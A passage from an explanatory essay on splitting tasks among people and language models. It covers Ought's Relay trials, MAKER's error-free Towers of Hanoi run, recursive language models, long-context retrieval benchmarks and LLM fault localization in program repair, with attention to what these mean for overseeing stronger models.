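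Ought's experiments support what Wentworth says about interfaces. The players in a Relay chain all wanted the same answer, but they still spent much of their time reading notes and looking for something useful to do. The experiments are weaker evidence for his more general claim that people are bad at splitting problems, because most of the players were strangers with little practice. They also do not show that any particular problem is impossible to split. Ought stopped working on Relay before it had tried experienced teams for long.

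### The replies

Several replies to Wentworth depend on differences between people and copies of a model. Economists mostly explain waste in organizations by assuming that members want different things, and their theories predict much less waste without that assumption. Copies of one model might have no such conflicts. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about twenty people who broadly shared a goal.

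A group house during the Covid pandemic gives some support to both sides. The housemates trusted one another, but they spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on, and most of the negotiating stopped. A simple procedure coordinated them when trust had not been enough, but somebody had to think of it first.

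Another reply is that small trials with people can't test very large trees. Supporters of factored cognition did not expect a handful of volunteers to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook that none of them had read. If each helper can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification would approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ helpers. Wentworth points out that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone who expects the opposite at enormous sizes needs a reason. Under this reply, Ought's results don't count against the plan, but success at that scale has no experimental support either, since nobody can run the experiment with people.

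Small trials can still test whether several ten-minute workers do a little better than one, as the plan requires. The four solved puzzles look like successes by that standard, because Ought expected a lone player to need at least 20 minutes.

Wentworth heard from a participant that progress on the puzzles mostly didn't accumulate, and that in the end one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. If so, splitting the work contributed little even when the players succeeded. This account is second-hand, though, and in Prize Strings the players did build on one another's work. Ought could have settled the question by giving a comparison group a single ten-minute turn on each of the same puzzles.

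The most promising reply is that workers can reuse strategies. Every new person in an organization has to learn its procedures, but a developer can build a procedure into a model once and run as many copies as needed. The Relay players had no agreed procedure and might have done much better with one. Wentworth accepts this, but he thinks that if so much depends on reusable strategies, supporters should put them at the centre of their proposals and test them on people first.

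Ought planned early on to make strategies reusable. Its 2018 program Affable stored the steps people took to answer a question and repeated them for similar questions. Ought reports that after a person had worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, the program could evaluate every other expression by itself. This shows that a split can be reused without limit. But the lambda calculus has fixed rules that determine the next step, so the person never had to guess which approach would work.

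Splitting an estimation question takes more judgement. To estimate how many cells are in a tiny species of frog, one can divide the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell, but somebody has to think of comparing volumes. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to split such questions. On questions kept out of the training data, the model's steps matched the human ones 15 percent of the time. Ought called this weak initial evidence that the approach might be promising. People had written all the training examples, and the model could learn from them only if they were in a rigid format.

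## Who supplies the split when language models do the work

Ought's volunteers had to invent their own splits. When researchers began giving divided tasks to language models, they usually wrote the split themselves, and the models only had to do the subtasks. Models have since taken over some of the splitting, and the strongest ones now solve hard problems that nobody has split for them.

### Splits written by researchers

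One of the five puzzles in the 2018 experiments on iterated amplification works like a trail through 64 lockers. Each locker contains a card with the number of a locker, no two cards are alike, and the question is where someone ends up after following, say, 37 cards. Christiano and colleagues wrote a short routine that splits this question into three: where the trail leads after 18 cards, where it leads after 18 more, and what number is on the last card. The model answers the first two, but the experiment supplies the number on any single card, so that answer is always correct. Because the routine roughly halves every trail, the model can learn short trails first and build up to long ones.

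A second model learned to imitate the routine. Across the five puzzles, this took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-written code, while a model that learned directly from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues expect learning to split to take far fewer examples than learning to solve on realistic tasks too, because they consider splitting "strictly easier" than solving without help. A model can learn to copy a split from relatively few examples once somebody has written it, but these figures don't measure how hard it is to write. Halving a trail is a standard programming trick, but the puzzle about shortest routes needed something less obvious. Its routine gets two candidates for the first step, one of which may be a random neighbor of the starting point, and uses the model's own estimates of distance to choose between them.

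Splitting a task can also be as hard as solving it. The teacher who wanted 8051 factored had to know the answer before she could reduce the job to one division for one child, but she didn't need to know it when she had 24 children. The difficulty of splitting a task therefore depends on the task and the number of helpers.

OpenAI later applied a fixed split to whole books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a program cut each book into chunks. A version of GPT-3 summarized the chunks, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. The purpose of the split was to let people judge each small summary without reading the book, and it did. The final summaries matched human quality for about 5 percent of the books, but they often read like a list of events. A fixed split makes this likely. If a letter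 in chapter 2 matters only in chapter 30, whoever summarizes chapter 2 has no reason to mention it, and no later step can put it back.

Questions don't come in chunks, so a program can't split them by length. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), the model split each question itself, following examples of good splits that the researchers had put in the prompt. In the strictest version, separate copies of the model answered the subquestions without seeing the original question. To test whether the written reasoning had really produced the answer, the researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. It changed more often with split questions than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Splitting also lowered accuracy somewhat, especially in the strictest version.

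### A million moves without an error

The largest demonstration of weak models doing split work is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), in which language models solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. When leading models in 2025 tried to write out all the moves themselves, they usually failed beyond five or six disks.

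A model that gets 99 percent of moves right will probably make a mistake within the first hundred. The researchers' system, MAKER, therefore makes a separate call to a model for every move. The model receives the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER requests each move several times and accepts the first answer to lead every other by k votes.

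The chance that this works follows from a short argument. Let p be the chance that one vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree with each other. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If we swap the right and wrong votes, we get a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. Both are equally long, but the original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so the swapped sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. Every winning sequence has such a partner, so the right answer wins a move with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). To finish s moves without an error, it must win all of them:

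P(success) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

For a model that is right 99 percent of the time and a task of a million moves, the formula gives these results:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of a million moves without error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four takes a little over four votes per move on average, so near-certain success takes about four times as many model calls as a single attempt that would certainly fail. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. But the method depends on small steps. If each call had to return 1,000 moves, a model with the same accuracy per move would get them all right about once in 23,000 tries, and the vote would need several of these correct answers.

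Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without extended reasoning. It got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9 percent chance of success with a lead of three. The run finished without an error.

The formula assumes that mistakes on the same move are independent, which wasn't quite true. Move 10,241, for example, took 18 votes. In both rival answers, the model mistook the first disk in a peg's list for the top one, when it was the bottom one. To make repeated mistakes like this rarer, MAKER discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words). Very long answers usually came from a confused model going in circles, and about one in ten was wrong.

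### The strategy in the prompt

Each of the million prompts also contained the strategy for the whole puzzle. It told the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move hadn't involved that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. With two disks, the small one goes to the middle peg, the large one to the third, and then the small one on top of the large one. The rule works for any even number of disks, but with an odd number the stack ends up on the middle peg.

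So the workers never had to plan anything, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They distinguish insights (ideas for how to solve a problem) from execution (following an idea through), and set out to test only execution. They also assume that somebody has already defined what counts as a step. Of the three test conditions, this is the one with a given split.

The result still isn't trivial, because other researchers had found that models fail at long tasks even when given a correct plan. Models could also come up with the strategy themselves, since it was the one they suggested most often when the researchers left it out. A model that is allowed to run code could even write a short program that prints every move. Finding the strategy was therefore probably easy for this puzzle, but it's unclear whether the method would work on a task whose strategy nobody knows yet.

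The puzzle is unusually convenient in two other ways. First, the next worker needs only the position and the last move, which fit on a few lines. In Relay, a player could open ten pages of notes and still not know what to do next. Second, the strategy determines every correct move, so the researchers could measure each model's error rate on a sample of moves before choosing a model and a value of k. A company with an unsolved problem couldn't do this, because it has no correct answers to compare against.

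*Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) also uses the Towers of Hanoi as a test, but doesn't require the shortest solution. A move counts as an error only if it breaks the rules or puts a disk back on the peg it came from, which leaves workers more choice of route. Checking the steps can't replace a plan, though, because a worker could make legal moves forever without getting any closer to solving the puzzle.

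Voting is also less reliable for choosing a plan than for carrying one out. Suppose a model proposes a good strategy 30 percent of the time and the same tempting but bad one the other 70 percent. If a strategy needs a lead of three votes to win, the good one would win only about 7 percent of the time, so voting does worse than taking a single proposal. The good strategy can still win if the bad proposals all differ from one another. But two good strategies may also differ, in wording or in substance, and split the vote. Meyerson and colleagues list such inexact matches among the problems they would have to solve before MAKER could handle insights.

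### Splits written by models

Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small test in which the models split the problems without being told how. Some calls to GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems and a rule for joining the answers. Other calls voted on the proposals, solved the pieces, and voted on the combined results. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and got 95 percent of six-digit multiplications right, better than a single call in both cases. But long multiplication is one of the most widely taught ways to split a problem, so the test doesn't show much about tasks that need a new split.

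In many practical systems, a strong model plans and weaker ones do the reading. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) pairs a small model on the user's own computer with a large paid one, so that the user can avoid paying for the large model to read a long document, such as a financial report. When the two models chatted about the document, the cost of the large model fell by a factor of about 30, but the pair reached only 87 percent of the large model's performance. The small model had trouble with multi-step instructions and long texts. *Minions* then had the large model write simple subtasks for short chunks of the document, which the small model worked on in parallel. With this change, the pair reached 97.9 percent of the large model's performance at a little under a fifth of the cost.

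This is a good way to save money, but the large model still decided what to look for, wrote the instructions and combined the results. Someone who hoped to use small, trusted models in place of a large one they don't trust would still depend on the large one for the work that needs the most judgement.

Whether several models do better than one also depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 180 configurations. An agent here is a model that takes actions, such as running a search, and sees the results. On financial analysis, where agents can look into different questions at once, a team with a coordinator did 80.9 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task where each action changes what is possible next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Teams also tended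 to help less, or do harm, once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks.

The Towers of Hanoi is completely sequential, yet MAKER solved it with a separate call for every move, so sequence alone can't make a task unsuitable for splitting. It seems to matter more whether each worker can hand over everything the next one needs. A short list of disks is enough in the puzzle, but most planning also requires the reasons for earlier choices, and writing those down for somebody else takes effort and loses detail.

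The best evidence that a model can split a problem it can't solve comes from a study of human programmers. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 30 programmers faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. Eleven of the programmers were experts, including six medalists from national or international olympiads. They received a program either as GPT-4 first wrote it or after GPT-4 had reorganized it into small functions, each with a description of its subtask, without changing its results on the test cases.

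| Programs repaired, out of 30 | Original program | Reorganized program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 9 | 19 |
| Experts | 17 | 27 |

With the reorganized programs, non-experts did about as well as experts who had only the originals. They also worked faster, taking 12 minutes instead of 40 to get the programs to pass 68 percent of test cases. Almost all of the benefit came from hard problems, and there was hardly any for problems that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes.

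GPT-4 was poor at repairing the programs itself. On one of the two problem collections, its repairs raised the share of fully correct programs by about three percentage points when it worked from the reorganized versions, and not at all when it worked from the originals. So GPT-4 could not do most of the task, but it could still split the task in a way that helped others do it. This supports Christiano and colleagues' view of splitting better than their own experiments do, because GPT-4 had to split messy programs that no one had divided before.

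Much of the help seems to have been in locating the fault. One reorganized program had a function for a special case with no piles and another for a special case with equal piles, and people quickly noticed that a third special case was missing. In another program, a function that checked whether the input was valid was plainly correct, so people knew the fault had to be elsewhere. GPT-4 produced the split from the faulty program alone, so the same help would be available in ordinary use.

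The model needed human experience to learn from. Wen and colleagues first had people repair programs that GPT-4 and other models had split in different ways, and scored each split by how good the program became and how quickly. The scores and their comments then served as examples for a model that criticized, revised and ranked new splits. The method resembles that of Zenkner and colleagues, who rewarded a decomposer when the solver did well with its proposals. A simple rule that turned every loop and condition into its own function was less useful to the programmers.

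When people chose which of two splits would help them more, they were right 49.5 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, was right 62.5 percent of the time after seeing examples of past repairs, and GPT-4 did better. If this holds for other kinds of work, people who design splits by intuition may do it badly even for tasks they know well. Poor prediction may also explain part of Ought's difficulty, since the Relay players had only their own sense of what the next person would find useful.

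The study's relevance to oversight is limited because all 30 test programs were faulty, while a reviewer usually doesn't know whether a program has a fault. The experiment therefore can't show how often a neat arrangement of small functions would lead people to approve a bad program or change a good one.

### Problems solved from a single prompt

By late 2026, the strongest models were solving research problems that no human had split into parts for them. On October 6, OpenAI released results from an internal model on 372 open problems in mathematics, out of about 4,000 that the model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of the 372 that were fully solved at 63 percent, with special cases solved for another 27 percent. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single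 prompt to a single agent.

The model didn't need a large hidden team of agents either. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues' very rough estimate is that this cost $100 to $1,000 per result, too little for the teams of 10,000 agents behind some earlier results.

These results count against the idea that difficult problems need a person to divide them. They are consistent with the smaller studies by Gowda and by Kim and colleagues, where dividing the work helped less, or did harm, when a single model was already good at the task.

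A model given a single prompt may still have divided the problem itself. Mathematicians divide proofs into lemmas, smaller results proved along the way, and a model can do the same in three hours of thinking. The day after the release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that nobody outside the company knew whether the model produced its proofs in one go or improved them over many rounds with a proof checker. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, with summaries of how the model had worked on them. For the rest, outsiders can't see how the model divided the work or whether the prompt contained a hint. A single prompt could include one, such as "compare it with 8100" in a contest about factoring 8051.

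The problems themselves came from mathematicians, who had stated them precisely and left them open, sometimes for decades. Each statement specified what the model had to prove or refute. Tasks such as finding out why customers are being charged twice, or whether a million lines of code contain a security flaw, don't start with such an exact statement. A strong model may need no help dividing one of these tasks but still have to search a lot of material before it finds the part that matters.

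## Finding a fact in a long text

A search for one sentence is the easiest kind to measure. In November 2023 the developer Greg Kamradt published code for such a test, *Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023). The tester inserts an unrelated sentence (the needle) into a long text (the haystack), then gives a language model the whole text and a question that only the needle answers. The tester repeats this with the needle at different depths and with texts of different lengths. Kamradt's needle was the claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and the question was what to do in San Francisco.

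*LLM Context Length Testing*, a set of slides, shows the first results for a version of GPT-4 that could read 128,000 tokens. The model began to miss the needle in the longest texts, mainly when the needle was between 10 and 50 percent of the way through. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports that the strongest models now reliably pass needle tests in texts of more than a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words.

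### Why the needle is easy to find

Suppose a thief has emptied a hotel's wine cellar without breaking the lock, and a detective has 600 pages of staff statements. On page 40 the housekeeper, Marta, mentions that she keeps the spare key in a teapot. To find out where Marta keeps the key, the detective can search for "spare key" and read the answer off the page. She doesn't have to understand anything else in the file. But she has no obvious word to search for if she wants to know who could have got in.

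Language models can use a similar shortcut. Their attention mechanism compares the question with a numerical label, called a key, for each earlier piece of text and draws most on the pieces whose keys match best. Words that appear in both the question and the needle tend to produce a good match. A perfect score on Kamradt's test therefore shows that a model can find a sentence that shares words with the question, which is much easier than most real searches.

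Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) point out in *One Thousand and One Pairs* that the needle may also stand out because it has nothing to do with the text around it. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma, which sells retrieval software, tested needles on two subjects in two haystacks. Models did better with off-subject needles in a haystack of essays, but the needle's subject made little difference in a haystack of scientific papers.

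### Harder needles

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun et al., 2024) kept the planted facts but made the tasks harder. It tested 17 models on 13 tasks, such as finding one planted fact among many similar ones, following a chain of variables that refer to each other, and listing the most frequent words in a text. All 17 models supposedly handled at least 32,000 tokens, and nearly all found a single planted fact almost perfectly. But at 32,000 tokens, only about half averaged at least 85.6 percent over the 13 tasks, the threshold for satisfactory performance. Qwen2 72B, one of the better open models, fell from 96.9 percent at 4,000 tokens to 53.7 percent at 128,000. Similar planted facts were particularly harmful. Filling the whole text with them lowered Yi-34B's score by about 40 percentage points at 256,000 tokens.

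The strongest models have since surpassed these scores on the needle tasks. But RULER's questions repeat words from the needle, which makes it easier to find. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed that help. In one of its texts, a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to supply the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. In a harder version, the question is about Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3 percent of the questions correctly when the text was short, but only 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the length it could accept.

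Chroma objects that most of these questions test general knowledge as well as search. But a model that gets 99 percent right in a short text evidently has the knowledge, so something else must cause the drop in longer texts. Modarressi and colleagues also tested questions that repeated the needle's wording. At 32,000 tokens, one model answered 98.5 percent of these correctly, compared with 56.2 percent of questions that needed one step of association, as with Dresden, and 25.9 percent of those that needed two, as with Saxony.

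Small models still have this weakness. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. Its NoLiMa score fell from 30.6 percent at 4,000 tokens to 4.0 percent at 32,000, while its score on an ordinary question-answering test fell only from 85.2 to 75.4 percent. This result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, which may do much better. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the NoLiMa texts to a million characters and requires models to cite the needle as well as answer the question. It concludes that models have more trouble finding the evidence than reading it.

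### The same questions with the location given

Chroma tested 18 models, including the leading ones of mid-2025, and tried to vary only the length of the text. Its researchers wrote eight needles for each of two questions, some closer in meaning to the question than others. The models did well with all eight in short texts. Their accuracy fell in longer texts, and faster for the needles that were less like the question. How deep in the text the needle was, which had mattered for GPT-4 in 2023, made no notable difference.

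Sentences that resembled the answer made the search harder. One question was about the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate, and the researchers added sentences about advice from a professor, or the worst advice from a classmate. Adding one such sentence lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. When unsure, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident but wrong answer.

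Chroma's most useful experiment comes close to comparing a model's performance when it must find the relevant information with its performance when that information is already found. Models answered 306 questions about a user's past conversations with a chat assistant. They received either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, which people had picked out beforehand. Every model did much better with the short version. One question asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the dates weren't there.

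The experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from searching, because the short version removes both the search and the extra length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer inputs reduce performance even when a model has found all the facts. If so, a system that locates the right passage should also remove the rest of the text before asking for an answer.

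### Noticing what is missing

Sometimes the detective needs to know what is missing from the file, such as a statement from the one employee whom nobody interviewed. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple form of this in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and proposed code changes, then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. The two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens. The F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and lists few that are still there.

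The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 percent. No model scored above 40 percent on the program changes. For comparison, Fu and colleagues gave three of the models poems with extra lines from *Harry Potter* and asked them to find the additions.

| F1 score on poems | Finding added lines | Finding missing lines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 99.5% | 73.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 99.5% | 32.8% |
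| GPT-4.1 mini | about 99.5% | 30.2% |

Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism is the cause, because a missing line leaves no keys in the shortened text for the question to match, as an added line would. To test this, they put a short marker wherever they had removed a line, and Claude's score on the program changes rose from 35.7 to 64.9 percent. The marker shows where a line is missing but not what the line contained, so this is another case in which being given the location makes the task much easier. The experiment supports the explanation without proving it, since a marker also helps a model that simply compares the two versions side by side.

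These models date from early 2025 and had to compare the texts by reading them. A short program can find every difference between two versions of a text, so a model that can write and run code should have no trouble with this test. But the program needs the original, and someone checking whether a safety report omits a failed experiment has only the report. They must work out from other knowledge what it ought to contain. Fu and colleagues left such cases out of their test and expect them to be harder.

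### Cutting the text and merging the answers

If long texts cause the trouble, the obvious remedy is to split them. The detective can cut her file into 60 ten-page pieces, give each piece and the same question to a separate copy of a model, and have one more copy merge the 60 answers.

This works well for the question about Marta's spare key. The copy that has page 40 reports the blue teapot, and the other 59 should report that they found nothing. Merging is then easy, unless some of the others report an answer anyway. If each does so 2 percent of the time, the merging copy will receive at least one false answer about 70 percent of the time. It can deal with this if every copy has to quote its evidence. The cuts can also separate sentences that need to be read together, for instance if Marta mentions the key at the bottom of one page and says "I keep it in the blue teapot" at the top of the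 next. Overlapping the pieces by a page mostly solves that.

Splitting a file can also work for confirming that something specific is missing. To confirm that nobody mentions a broken window, 60 copies of a model can check ten pages each. Every copy has to be right, but each has a specific thing to look for. If the question is what the file leaves out, no single piece contains the answer.

The question of who could have got in is harder. On page 310, the night porter says that he couldn't sleep on Saturday and made himself tea in the blue teapot. He could easily have seen the key. The copy with page 40 reports that Marta had a spare key. The copy with page 310 reasonably reports nothing, because its ten pages don't connect tea with the cellar. The merging copy therefore receives no information about the porter and names only Marta.

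Cutting a text into pieces fails when what a worker should report from one piece depends on what is in another. For example, the copy with page 310 has no reason to report a teapot until someone has read page 40, which shows that teapots matter. Cutting can still work when facts matter only together. Parity depends on every bit, but workers can compute it in pieces because what each should report is specified in advance.

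There are several ways around this, and each has a cost:

- The detective can ask in rounds. After the first round she sees the teapot in Marta's statement and asks all 60 copies who used it. This finds the porter, but somebody has to recognize that the teapot is worth asking about, and each further link in the chain takes another round.
- She can have one copy read the pieces in order and keep notes. That works here because page 40 comes first. If the porter's statement came before Marta's, the notes would probably not mention the tea.
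- She can give copies every possible pair of pieces. There are 1,770 pairs, so the copies together would read the file 59 times, and a chain of three facts could still escape them.

A security flaw that arises from two harmless-looking lines in different files poses the same problem.

### Letting the model choose the cuts

Asking in rounds is the most promising of these methods, but someone has to choose each new question. Zhang and colleagues have the model choose. In a recursive language model, a program stores the long text outside the model, in an environment where the model can run code. At first the model receives only the question, the length of the text and perhaps its opening lines. It then writes code to print a passage, search for a word, or cut the text into pieces and send each piece to another model with a question. It receives a shortened version of the results and writes more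 code until it has an answer. In the hotel case, it could search for "spare key", read page 40, then search for "teapot" and find page 310.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5 mini answering questions about the pieces. They also tested a version in which GPT-5 could run code but not call another model.

| Task and length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with code | With code and GPT-5 mini | Average cost: alone / with both |
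|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions over 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | 0% | 88.0% | 91.3% | – / $0.99 |
| Questions about a program (23,000 to 4.2 million) | 24.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% | $0.13 / $0.11 |
| Totals that depend on almost every entry (131,000) | 44.0% | 36.0% | 56.0% | $0.14 / $0.43 |
| Lists of matching pairs of users (32,000) | 0.1% | 43.9% | 58.0% | $0.16 / $0.33 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the research questions because the documents were far too long for it. Some of the programs in the other task were also too long. Both tasks require finding a few relevant passages, and running code produced most of the improvement on them. Passing pieces to a second model added only three or four points. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 percent on the research questions once the researchers put the documents in a file it could search. Splitting the reading among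 many calls helped much more when the answer depended on nearly every entry.

On the research questions, the average run cost 99 cents, although Zhang and colleagues estimate that reading all the documents once with GPT-5 mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75. GPT-5 saved money by guessing useful search words and reading only part of the material. This is sensible, but it may miss a passage whose wording the model didn't expect, as in NoLiMa. The researchers made sure that the 1,000 documents contained the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how often the system would give up too early, or invent an answer, when there was nothing to find.

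The matching-pairs task is easier to split than it looks. One question asks for all pairs of users who have each asked at least one question about a number or a place. Every answer involves two users, but the question specifies in advance which property of each entry matters. The smaller model can therefore label the entries separately, and a few lines of code can then list the pairs. Some of the gain may also come from having a program write out a very long list, which GPT-5 alone would have to produce word by word. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the system would notice the porter's tea.

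Costs also varied widely around the average. The typical run was cheaper than asking GPT-5 directly, but a few runs in which the system had trouble finding an answer were very expensive. Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, sent almost everything to other models, making thousands of calls for simple tasks, until the researchers added a warning to its instructions.

The model gets some help in choosing where to cut the text. Its instructions explain, with examples, how to cut a text, question each piece and merge the answers. Zhang and colleagues varied these examples on the task that requires totals and found that good ones greatly improved both the first split and the final accuracy, even when they came from an unrelated task. The system often recovered from a bad first split, but a good one made success more likely.

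Advice on splitting mattered even more in a test of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another. A newer model, GPT-5.2, solved 38.7 percent of them alone and 50.6 percent as a recursive language model. With detailed written advice on how to divide such problems, the recursive version solved 65.6 percent. On the mathematics problems, the recursive version solved 5.6 percent without the advice and 32.0 percent with it, while GPT-5.2 alone solved 26.0 percent. The advice was general and contained no answers, so a developer could supply it in ordinary use, but the people who wrote it knew what kind of problem was coming. When GPT-5.2 received similar advice without the ability to run code and call other models, its overall score fell to 28.6 percent.

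Small models had trouble directing the search. Qwen3-8B, about a sixtieth the size of Qwen3-Coder, did poorly at first. Zhang and colleagues then trained it on about 1,000 recorded runs of the larger model, from tasks unrelated to the test, and its scores rose by a median of 28 percent. They trained it only to direct the search because they thought a general-purpose model could already answer questions about the pieces.

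## Locating a fault compared with fixing it

While a detective looking for a spare key can search the file for the word "key", a programmer usually can't find a fault that way, because faulty code looks much like the code around it. But the programmer can run the program and watch it fail. Researchers who study automatic program repair have used such failures to measure locating and fixing faults separately, and others have made similar measurements for mistakes in written reasoning.

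### Ranking code by its failing tests

The classic automatic method of fault localization records which lines of a program each test runs. It then ranks a line higher if failing tests run it and passing tests don't. A widely used formula, called Ochiai, gives each line this score:

score = n_f / √(N_f × (n_f + n_p))

Here *N_f* is the number of failing tests, *n_f* is the number of failing tests that run the line, and *n_p* is the number of passing tests that run it. A line scores 1 if every failing test runs it and no passing test does.

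Suppose the subscription service has ten tests. Two renew a subscription during the repeated hour in October, and both fail. Six renew on ordinary days and pass, and the other two don't involve renewals and also pass. The faulty line in the scheduler runs in all eight renewal tests, so it scores 2/√(2 × 8) = 0.5. The code that starts the program runs in all ten tests and scores 0.45. A harmless line that notes the clock change in a log runs only in the two failing tests and scores 1, so a programmer who trusted the ranking would look there first.

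Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* that most researchers who test language models on program repair skip locating the fault. These researchers take the location from the developer's eventual fix and give the model the faulty function, or even mark the faulty lines. This assumption of perfect localization lets them compare models on the repair alone, but a new bug has no developer's fix to take the location from.

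To measure how much the assumption matters, Campos and colleagues used 100 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in open-source Java programs. Each bug could be fixed by changing a single function. Six models received the faulty function, the same function with a comment marking the faulty lines, or the three functions that a tool ranked as most suspicious. A repair counted if the program then passed its tests.

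| Share of attempts that fixed the bug | Faulty function given | Faulty lines marked | Three functions chosen by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 27.8% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.4% | 20.4% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.3% | 14.3% | 2.4% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 22.8% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 17.2% | 18.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 7.4% | 11.8% | 1.6% |

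The tool's three candidates included the faulty function for only 28 of the 100 bugs. For the other 72, the models were given only irrelevant code and had almost no chance of fixing the bug. Even when the faulty function was among the three, the models did worse than when they were given it alone, presumably because they also had to choose which function to fix.

Fixing was also hard, although these results make locating look harder. Given the faulty function, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in only 19 percent of its attempts, while the tool put that function in its top three for 28 percent of the bugs. The models had little information because none of these prompts included a failing test. When Campos and colleagues gave them the faulty function with its failing tests and error messages, Claude's success rate rose to 45 percent and o3-mini's to 49 percent. With that information, locating the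 fault became the tighter limit, at 28 percent.

A language model asked to locate a fault may not find it. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave four models faulty Java files from Defects4J and asked which lines were wrong. With ten tries, the best result was 5.8 percent without a bug report and 23.9 percent with one. The test was strict because a model that found three of four faulty lines got no credit, and a programmer can often fix a bug in more than one place. When a file had only one faulty line, the best model found it 46 percent of the time with a bug report.

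### Why a location is hard to check

Running the tests checks a patch automatically, at least roughly, but no similar check exists for the location of a fault. Suppose a model blames the scheduler for the double charge and patches it, but the renewal still runs twice. The model may have chosen the wrong place, or chosen the right place and written a bad patch. Suppose the model instead blames the payment code and changes that code to refuse a second charge on the same day. The customer's test now passes, but the scheduler still triggers every such renewal twice.

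*ExpeRepair* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair system that learns from its own past work. The system stores which tests and patches succeeded, because it can run them to check. It keeps no such record for localization, which Mu and colleagues say "lacks an automated oracle". They considered saving only the locations that led to a successful patch, but expected this to leave too narrow a range of examples.

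The tests are an imperfect check on patches too, because they cover only what somebody thought to test. And a system can locate faults well without being able to check each guess. ExpeRepair chooses the suspicious files and lines itself, writes a test that reproduces the reported problem, and tries several patches against it. With Claude 4 Sonnet, it fixed 74.6 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from popular Python projects, without being told where the bugs were.

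### Bugs that stay unfixed when the location is known

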